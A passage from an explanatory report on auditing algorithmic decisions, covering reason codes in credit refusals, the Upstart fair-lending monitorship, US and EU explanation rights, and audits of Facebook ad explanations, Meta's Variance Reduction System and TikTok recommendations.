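| Score | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gap to the applicant | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Part of the gap due to late payments | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Part of the gap due to credit in use | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The top reason changes from late payments to credit use when reference B replaces reference A, even though the model, the applicant and the size of the gap stay the same.

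In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit records to measure how often the leading reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group. They refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and compared each with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Switching from 50 chosen at random to the 50 whom the model treated most like the applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which was known because the records were simulated, changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered much more than the model's errors.

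In Sudjianto and Burakov's most striking case, an applicant had one seriously late account and used 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly drawn passers also used 53% of their credit on average, so credit use contributed −0.07 to the gap, while late payment contributed 1.87. The similar passers had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, credit use became the top reason at 1.14, and late payment fell to 0.61. The case isn't typical, because they picked it for the size of this change.

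Everyone in both comparison groups had narrowly passed, and the regulator's example of applicants "at or slightly above" the passing score doesn't clearly rule out either group. A lender could therefore try several comparison groups and keep the one that produced the least awkward reasons, without any arithmetic error. An auditor can guard against this by checking that the lender chose its comparison group before seeing the results.

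Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice narrows the choice of reference. The applicant wants to know why they failed to qualify, so the reference should be someone close to the cut-off. The 75th-percentile reference in the Wells Fargo demonstration is far from it, because its risk was 1.6% and anyone with a risk of up to 25% would have passed. Nair and colleagues discuss closer references but leave the choice open.

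### Disagreement over what counts as faithful

Even when the reference is settled, researchers disagree about how to test whether an explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues put eight published criteria into a common mathematical form. They also showed that, among three well-known criteria, any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Two of those three are easy to apply to a credit refusal. Let $s(x)$ be the model's support for refusing applicant $x$, and let $R$ be the set of factors that the explanation names. Sufficiency is the support lost when only the named factors remain, and comprehensiveness is the support lost when they are gone:

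$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a clean record scores 0.1. Late payments, heavy credit use, or both add 0.5, and many inquiries add 0.2, so an applicant with all three problems scores 0.8.

| Reason named | Score with only this problem | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this problem | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
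|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Many inquiries | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Late payments are the more faithful reason by the sufficiency criterion, and many inquiries by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues don't think either criterion is mistaken. In their view, faithfulness requires an explanation to make a true claim about the model, but a bare list of factors could mean either that these factors were enough for a refusal or that the applicant would have done better without them. The choice between these meanings has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

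They apply this to the Wells Fargo method with their own example. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But fixing either credit history or credit use would remove the whole 4, more than fixing late payments or inquiries would. If the credit-use figure in the applicant's file was wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

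Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier table, fixing either late payments or heavy credit use alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the penalty in place. A notice based on single fixes would mention neither, though together they account for most of the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues leave this problem open. An auditor who calls a lender's reasons faithful should state which criterion they used and why it suits a notice.

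FinRegLab, a research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test commercial explanation tools, and published the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Seven technology companies applied their tools to credit models of varying complexity, and the researchers also tried open-source methods. They judged the tools on three qualities:

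- fidelity: whether the inputs a tool named really drove the model's predictions
- consistency: whether different tools named the same inputs
- usability: whether the output would help a lender comply with the law

They tested fidelity partly by changing the inputs that a tool had named and measuring how far the predicted risk moved. Some tools reliably found inputs that mattered, even in complex models, but none was best at every task. This test is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency, so a tool that did well on it might do worse on a test of sufficiency.

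### The Upstart monitorship

The other check is for disparities between groups. The monitorship of Upstart is an unusually detailed public example. Upstart runs a lending platform whose machine learning model helps partner banks approve and price personal loans, using unconventional data such as an applicant's education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. The agreement was to run for two years from the first report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), and the monitor issued its final report in March 2024.

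Upstart cooperated with the audit, sharing loan data and details of its modelling. Before testing began, it switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted for lower average incomes among graduates of minority-serving colleges. For example, if those graduates earned $40,000 on average and graduates of one such college earned $44,000, Upstart would treat that college's graduates as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges.

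Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) follows the three questions that US courts ask about disparate impact:

- Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
- Does it serve a legitimate business need?
- Could a less discriminatory alternative also serve that need?

The monitor calculated impact ratios by comparing each group's approval rate with that of a fixed comparison group, such as non-Hispanic white applicants for race, rather than the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives if the difference was also statistically significant. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule's 0.80. Unlike auditors in New York, the monitor estimated applicants' race, and it left out groups for which the estimates were unreliable.

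Black applicants had an approval-rate ratio below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022. Women had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. Some groups paid higher interest rates, though none of these differences reached the monitor's threshold. The monitor compared only people who would have been eligible for a loan from at least one partner bank, so the approval gap came mainly from Upstart's model rather than the banks' criteria. The monitor did not adjust for creditworthiness, because a model can rely on legitimate criteria and still have a less discriminatory alternative.

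**Proxies.** Using a close proxy for race counts as intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, even if approval rates are equal. The monitor treated an input as a close proxy if it helped the model solely or largely because of its correlation with a protected characteristic. It found no strong evidence of such inputs. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but they also predicted repayment for other reasons. Upstart nevertheless formalised a policy of capping certain time-related inputs and extended it at the monitor's request. With a 20-year cap, for instance, a 40-year credit history would count as 20 years.

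The monitor tested inputs one at a time. A machine learning model can combine several harmless-looking inputs into a proxy for race, and these tests would not detect that.

**Less discriminatory alternatives.** To look for a less discriminatory model, the monitor ran an automated search through many combinations of Upstart's inputs and also adjusted the training settings. It measured each new model's accuracy and approval gap, and ruled out models that created a significant new disparity for another group. It found one that would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants and would probably have met Upstart's needs. But Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor did not recommend adopting that alternative. It recommended that Upstart run the same search on its current and future models.

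### How accurate an alternative has to be

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender must give up. Their disagreement concerns the third legal question, and the answer determines whether a search for alternatives can lead to any change.

Upstart measures its model's error by cross-validation. It splits past loans into equal parts called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until it has tested on each fold. In the following made-up example, lower numbers are better.

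| Error in each fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative | 484 | 493 | 505 | 514 | 523 | 503.8 |
| Difference | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

Upstart looks at the bottom row. The alternative is worse in every fold, so the difference is statistically significant and Upstart would reject it.

The monitor looks at how much the current model's own error varies. The standard error of its average is

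$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{15.8}{\sqrt{5}} = 7.1$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation across the $k$ folds. The current model's average could therefore easily have been anywhere from 492.9 to 507.1, which the monitor calls the Uncertainty Interval. The alternative's 503.8 lies inside it. The monitor's argument is that Upstart accepted this uncertainty when it launched the current model, so it would struggle to argue that a model within the same range fails to meet its needs. With Upstart's real data, the interval was 10 points on either side.

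The monitor also tested whether small performance differences seen in development persist on later loans. It trained a model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse in development but 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets. This evidence is helpful but not strong, because it comes from a simplified version of Upstart's model and a single later quarter, and because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs the alternative should leave out.

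Upstart's statistical objections are reasonable. Comparing two models fold by fold is a better way to tell which is more accurate, and the monitor's interval doesn't measure how much a loss of accuracy would cost. The interval also depends on the number of folds, and shrinks to about 5 points with the 15 that Upstart normally uses. But the monitor was asking whether the loss matters, and a statistically significant loss can be trivial. Upstart usually wants an improvement of at least one point before it replaces a model. Some other lenders accept a set drop in performance, such as 5% on a standard measure, when they consider alternatives.

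Upstart replied that it differs from a bank because it depends on outside lenders and investors, who care a great deal about accuracy. The monitor estimated that an alternative model would probably benefit Upstart directly but affect its lending partners, which could hurt Upstart later. An alternative was practically as good as the current model at predicting default alone, without early repayment.

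Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) that a strict standard could reduce testing to "window-dressing". Developers tune the current model to do well on a particular measure, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart, because no court had ruled on a comparable case.

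Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It improved the disparity tests it runs before every model update, and adopted the 0.90 threshold and the proxy tests. It also developed a new search technique, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is used to detect disparities in the first and feed back corrections. For approval gaps, it planned to use this technique only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart said its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor had not verified this.

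### Why removing the blamed input may not help

If explanations show that one input lowers many Black applicants' scores, deleting it may change very little, because other inputs often carry the same information. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two duplicate records of late payments, where removing either one loses no information.

Suppose a model adds one point of risk for each missed payment and one for each past-due account, and every applicant has equal numbers of the two. Group B averages 0.3 more of each than group A.

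| | Weight on missed payments | Weight on past-due accounts | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Retrained without missed payments | – | 2 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |

The retrained model makes exactly the same decisions. Missed payments no longer appear in its explanations, which might convince a careless auditor that the developer had solved the problem. Real inputs rarely match this closely, so deleting one usually has some effect. But the retrained model may rely instead on an input that differs even more between the groups, which will widen the gap.

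Upstart's monitor found a disparity for Black applicants but no single input that acted as a close proxy for race, so it retrained whole models with different combinations of inputs and measured the disparity each time. The FinRegLab and Stanford researchers also found that dropping the inputs most associated with a disparity worked poorly, and that automated searches across many models did better.

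Adverse action notices are a particularly poor guide to which factors to remove from a model to reduce a disparity. A notice explains why one applicant scored worse than a chosen reference, whereas a disparity is a difference between two groups' results. A factor that affects both groups equally can be the top reason in thousands of notices and contribute nothing to the disparity.

### US rules in late 2026

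The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule amending Regulation B on April 22, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule took effect on July 21 and removed the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed.

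The effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law group NCLC, objects that the bureau contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The change carries out the same April 2025 executive order that led the EEOC to close disparate-impact charges in employment. The statute has not changed, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans.

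The new rule removes much of the federal pressure on personal loan companies such as Upstart to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The ban on disparate treatment remains, so lenders still have reason to test for proxies. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. During the monitorship, Upstart had proposed such a programme with lower rates for applicants from certain neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to help design it.

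Lenders must still send refused applicants accurate notices of the reasons. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither the statute nor the official interpretation changed. Applicants can learn from a notice why they were refused, but not how often the lender refuses people like them.

### European rights to an explanation

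In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice clarified what they should get in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer used this right to ask how the assessment worked.

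The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could describe the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

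This is more than a US notice has to include. For the applicant above, with two late payments and 60% of their credit in use, a US lender that used reference A could give late payments as the main reason. Yet without any late payments the applicant would still have scored 2.4 and failed, while with no credit in use they would have scored 2.0 and passed. An explanation of the kind the Court suggested could include both facts. But a European applicant has to ask for the explanation, and the right to it applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

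Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessments of people's creditworthiness, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026. As the National Law Review reported, the amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so a borrower might argue that it kept its original date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so lenders will probably treat December 2027 as the date from which they must give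 these explanations.

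## Facebook advertising: one system audited for its explanations and for its fairness

Facebook began explaining its ads after users and regulators raised concerns about targeting, whereas US lenders explain refusals because the law requires it. Facebook put a "Why am I seeing this?" button next to each ad, and researchers tested whether the explanations were true. Other researchers tested whether Facebook showed job and housing ads to some groups more than others. Only the research on who saw the ads contributed to a court-supervised change to the system.

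*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) describes three stages by which an ad reaches a Facebook user. Facebook first infers users' attributes, such as an interest in video games, from what they do on the site and elsewhere. An advertiser then chooses which attributes to target. Finally, Facebook runs an auction to decide which of the competing ads each person sees. The "Why am I seeing this?" button explained the advertiser's choices, and a separate Ad Preferences Page listed the inferred attributes. Neither explained the auction, which the audit also left out because its outcome depends on every competing advertiser and every available user.

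### Buying ads to know the true targeting

Outsiders usually can't check Facebook's explanation of why a user saw an ad, because only Facebook and the advertiser know how the advertiser targeted it. Andreou and colleagues therefore bought ads themselves, recorded the attributes they selected, and compared these with the explanations users saw.

To collect the explanations, the researchers wrote a browser extension and persuaded 35 colleagues and relatives to install it. The extension recorded 26,173 ads of all kinds. Getting their own ads in front of so few people was harder, so the researchers targeted attributes that the volunteers had, often restricted the audience to the city where most volunteers lived, and typically bid 25 euros per thousand views when Facebook suggested 7 or 8. The ads recommended holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer,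 and these produced 254 explanations from 14 people.

The explanations usually gave a definite reason ("One reason you're seeing this ad is...") and listed possible reasons ("There may be other reasons..."). The audit judged these two parts differently. In an example from a talk by Andreou and colleagues, an advertiser targets people interested in both koalas and kangaroos. A complete explanation names both animals. Saying that the advertiser wants people interested in wallabies is incorrect, and saying that it *may* want them is misleading.

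To test whether the explanations were complete, the auditors ran 51 campaigns that required users to have two attributes and 28 that required three. Every explanation named only one attribute. When the attributes were of the same type, the explanation named the most common one in all 52 cases tested. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it named video games.

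When the types differed, Facebook chose in a fixed order: demographic attributes first, then interests, then the advertiser's own contact lists, then behaviours. An advertiser targeting only expatriates, a category Facebook classed as a behaviour, could exploit this by also requiring an interest that nearly everyone shares. The explanation would then show the interest. Explanations also never listed exclusions, so users could not learn that an advertiser had excluded people with some attribute.

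Andreou and colleagues report no case in which the definite part of an explanation named an attribute they had not chosen. The reasons Facebook listed as merely possible were less reliable. In 65 campaigns they specified no location, yet every explanation gave living in or near a particular place as a possible reason for seeing the ad. Facebook had apparently filled in the user's current location. Andreou and colleagues did not think Facebook meant to mislead anyone.

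About 45% of the attributes Facebook offered US advertisers, including income and net worth, came from data brokers such as Acxiom. If an advertiser used one of these attributes, the ad explanation named the broker but not the attribute. The Ad Preferences Page left these attributes out. A Facebook representative said this was deliberate, because Facebook had not collected the data itself.

A single counterexample shows that Facebook's explanations are not always complete, so this finding holds even though the fourteen people studied are not a representative sample of Facebook's users. The rules about which attribute appears are less certain because they are based on a few dozen campaigns.

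### Identical targeting, different audiences

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of enabling housing discrimination. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's ad delivery system played a part. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) provided such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent more than $8,500 on ads, keeping the target audience, budget and timing the same within each experiment while varying the ads' content.

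Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women an ad reached, but not the racial breakdown. It does report regions, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to make region a proxy for race.

| Region | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

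A person who sees an ad in Raleigh is almost certainly white if the ad was targeted at audience A, and Black if it was targeted at audience B. The researchers could cancel out differences between the regions by running an ad to both audiences.

An ad's content had a large effect on who saw it. A bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male on average, and a cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female, though neither ad targeted men or women. Most of this difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the pictures while the ads were running, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour.

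The skew was there from the start, before many people had seen the ads, so it didn't begin with men clicking on the bodybuilding ad and Facebook then looking for more men. To test whether Facebook's software was responding to the pictures themselves, Ali and colleagues made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When they targeted all US users, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached audiences that were about 60% male, and ads with feminine ones about 45%, whether or not a person could see the picture. Facebook's software must therefore have been classifying the images and using the result to decide who would find the ad relevant. The researchers traced the cause this far by changing one thing at a time, with only black-box access and no explanation method.

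Market forces also affected who saw an ad. The same ad's audience was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one, probably because women are more expensive to advertise to and an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions to reach them.

The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white in the most extreme case. The audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the ads were competing for the same people at the same time.

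The gender figures are more reliable than the racial ones. The job ads went to a larger audience in which all the white voters lived in one set of regions and all the Black voters in the other, so regional differences in job preferences could look like racial skew. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem with their housing ads by running them to both audience A and audience B. The audiences that saw these ads ranged from about 51% to more than 72% Black. The audience for an unrelated comparison ad was near the top of that range, so some of the housing ads reached noticeably fewer Black users than an ordinary ad would have.

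### Why each audit missed what the other found

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women fit an advertiser's targeting for a job ad, and Facebook shows it to 90 of the men and 10 of the women. All 100 click the button for an explanation and read that the advertiser wants to reach adults in the United States. This is true and covers everything the advertiser specified. But nobody can tell from it that men were nine times as likely to see the ad, and the 990 women who never saw the ad get no explanation.

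The explanation audit could not have found the skew. Andreou and colleagues tried to keep the auction from affecting their results by bidding high, choosing tiny audiences, and setting Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to click. They also had only 14 recipients, far too few to compare groups.

Ali and colleagues could not have found the faulty explanations either, because they worked from the advertiser's statistics and never saw what the button displayed. Their percentages would have been the same if Facebook had explained every ad perfectly. Facebook could also have delivered every ad in equal proportions and still named one attribute out of three in its explanations.

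### The Variance Reduction System

The housing department's case went to the Justice Department, which sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, on June 21, 2022, and settled the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, it was the federal government's first suit over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The suit challenged Facebook's ad delivery algorithms, its targeting by protected traits, and its tool for finding people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience.

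Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta also stopped using the tool for housing ads, agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options related to protected traits, and built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct delivery.

The housing department had accused Facebook before Ali and colleagues published, so their audit did not start the case. But it supplied public evidence on delivery, the point on which Facebook had said there was none. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit it, along with journalists, civil rights audits and other academic work, with showing that delivery had to change. (Aleksandra Korolova is an author of both papers.)

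The system works as follows:

1. The advertiser labels an ad as being about housing, employment or credit. Meta also looks for such ads and refuses to run them without the label.
2. Meta takes the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad in the past 30 days. It calculates what share of all the ad views in this audience went to each group, which it calls the eligible ratio.
3. Once the ad is running, VRS repeatedly measures what share of this ad's views each group has received, the delivery ratio. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal codes, with some random noise added for privacy.
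4. It compares the two sets of shares.
5. It raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring them closer together.

The comparison in the fourth step is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \bigl|\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\bigr|$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. This isn't the variance of ordinary statistics. It is roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to make the two distributions match. If men make up 45% of the eligible ratio but receive 60% of an ad's views, the variance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15$.

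The bids matter because of how the auction ranks ads:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to click or take whatever other action the advertiser wants. In the following made-up auction, a rival ad has a total value of 0.060 for every user.

| | A man | A woman |
|---|---|---|
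| Bid | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Estimated action rate | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Quality score | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total value | 0.070 (wins) | 0.050 (loses) |
| Bid after VRS | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Total value after VRS | 0.058 (loses) | 0.062 (wins) |

In the real system, a machine learning model gets a numerical summary of the user, without their gender or race, and the latest measurement of variance. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. The summary presumably carries some information about gender and race, or the adjustments could not shift views between groups. So Meta seems to be correcting one model's use of proxies for gender and race with a second model that also uses them.

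### Targets and outside verification

In January 2023, the parties agreed on targets for the percentage of housing ads that must have a variance of at most 10%, and the percentage that must have a variance of at most 5%. Ads with fewer than 300 views don't count. The consultancy Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August 2024.

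| | Target, ads with at least 300 views | Achieved | Target, ads with more than 1,000 views | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse's own calculation matched Meta's figures exactly, but it started from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, so Guidehouse could check the arithmetic but not whether Meta had counted the views correctly. Guidehouse also tested Meta's procedures on artificial data and found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. It judged Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent.

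Imana and colleagues also criticise the targets. VRS counts views, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has an even split. Every ad also counts equally, whatever its size, so Meta could meet the racial target of 81% without adjusting the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of 32,867 political ads on Meta's platforms, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all views. The researchers have no evidence that Meta leaves the largest ads unadjusted, but they recommend that the reviewer check for it.

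### Testing the system with paired ads

Imana and colleagues then tested VRS without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad so that VRS would apply, and once without the label. None of the ads was actually for housing, because running a housing ad without the label would break Meta's rules. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each of the six ads three times for race and three times for gender, which made 36 pairs.

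The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender needed less correction because its variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS.

These results assume that the ads VRS adjusted were delivered, on average, in the eligible ratio. Outsiders can't see that ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of those same ads, which will tend to be close to their own average. The estimate was 42% Black and 58% white for an audience that nominally had equal numbers of both. The researchers attributed this to differences in how many people's records matched a Facebook account. If VRS were steering every ad to the same wrong proportion, this test would not reveal it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that VRS makes very different ads reach similar audiences, but weaker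 evidence that it meets the target in the settlement.

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement doesn't cover. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, its audience was about 43% Black. With an employment or credit label, it was 55% to 60% Black, not far from the 60% to 65% with no label. This result comes from a single ad with three repetitions, but it suggests that Meta applies a looser standard to ads without court oversight.

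VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.0%. For the hair product ad, both groups lost reach in four of six comparisons, and their shares became more equal because the better-served group lost more. A variance target permits this because it doesn't constrain the total number of people who see an ad.

The researchers also tried a much simpler method, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each group saw more of the ads in the vast majority of comparisons with VRS, at a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers can't do this themselves, because the settlement bars them from targeting protected traits, but Meta could do it for them. In the credit audits' terms, budget splitting is a candidate for a less costly alternative, although an equal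 budget does not guarantee equal views.

### After the court's oversight

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026, and the docket contained no extension as of November 2025. Unless the parties later agreed to an extension, the targets and reviews have lapsed, and Meta can now loosen or switch off VRS without breaching the settlement. An extension seems unlikely, given the April 2025 executive order on disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, so private groups could sue if delivery became skewed again, but they would have to gather evidence from outside the company, as Ali and colleagues did.

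The settlement's main terms did not improve explanations. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS has changed their bids or costs, and an explanation of the advertiser's targeting would not reveal these changes to users.

Meta has changed the "Why am I seeing this?" button for other reasons. In March 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, the company said it would stop offering data brokers' attributes to advertisers. Ending this kind of targeting also removed the worst of the vague explanations. In July 2019 Facebook began to show more of the interests and categories that had matched a user with an ad, instead of one or two. In February 2023 Meta added a summary of the activities that may inform the machine learning models that deliver ads.

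The 2019 change addressed the fault that Andreou and colleagues had documented most thoroughly. It's hard to credit their audit with the change, because journalists had made similar complaints and Facebook was under pressure over privacy from several directions. The 2023 change finally added some information about delivery, but "may inform" is the kind of wording that let the old explanations mislead people without being strictly false.

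### TikTok's explanations and the Digital Services Act

TikTok also tells users why it recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou audited these explanations in 2024 with automated accounts, some of which did nothing while others liked, shared or followed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 audit found many explanations were very general, such as that the video was popular in the user's country. Others cited actions the account had never taken, such as commenting on a similar video.

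Under the Facebook audit's definitions, an explanation that cites a comment nobody wrote is incorrect, which is worse than misleading. The auditors could disprove a statement about an account's behaviour because they knew everything their accounts had done. The general explanations are harder to judge. The auditors had not chosen the videos the way Andreou and colleagues had chosen the targeting, so they could not tell whether popularity was the real reason.

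The EU's Digital Services Act made some disclosure of this kind compulsory. Platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, say which criteria matter most, and describe any options users have for changing those parameters. They must also tell people who see an ad the main parameters used to target it. The largest platforms must be audited every year, and the auditor must give an opinion on compliance that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

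The duty on recommender systems concerns a general description, so a platform could describe its system accurately in its terms and still give false reasons for recommending individual videos. An auditor who only compared the terms with the company's internal documents would miss the problem that Mousavi and colleagues found. The duty on ads is closer to the button that Andreou and colleagues tested, and an auditor could check it by buying ads, as they did. This duty also requires more than Facebook's original explanations gave if "main parameters" includes the platform's own predictions of relevance, as it arguably should.

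### How long the findings last

Yearly auditing relies on findings holding for about a year. Mosnar and colleagues tested a longer interval by repeating audits of how TikTok personalises its "For You" feed in January and February 2025. Boeker and Urman had done the main earlier audit more than three and a half years before. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of new automated accounts that differed in only one respect, such as location or how long they watched certain kinds of videos, and measured how much the two feeds diverged. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions.

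Just getting the old audits to work took about nine person-months. TikTok had changed its web pages, added live streams and much longer videos, and started quietly restricting some suspicious accounts. Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the repeat, watching had the strongest effect, and it grew if the account watched a video for longer or more than once.

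This doesn't prove that TikTok had changed its algorithm. When the researchers requested their accounts' data under EU privacy law, they found signs that TikTok had ignored some of the likes and follows. Following did not seem to work on the website even for ordinary accounts. A different choice of measure could also produce completely different findings from the same data. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the researchers ran some tests twice within a short period and got matching results.

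Mosnar and colleagues conclude that the findings of one-off audits often hold only in the short term. Their study compares two points more than three years apart, so it doesn't show how long findings hold. This is a problem for regulators, who need to repeat the original test after ordering a change. If the test no longer runs, or gives different results for unrelated reasons, they can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem.

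Earlier findings about TikTok may not have applied to most users, even at the time. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out that most audits of TikTok used its website, while about two thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices. They found a way to audit the app and to copy an account by replaying its history to TikTok. They could then compare two accounts that had the same history but behaved differently from then on, a design similar to the paired ads on Facebook. Marking videos as "Not Interested" usually reduced unwanted content more than skipping them did. But many accounts that stopped marking videos and began watching the topic again soon had feeds full of it.

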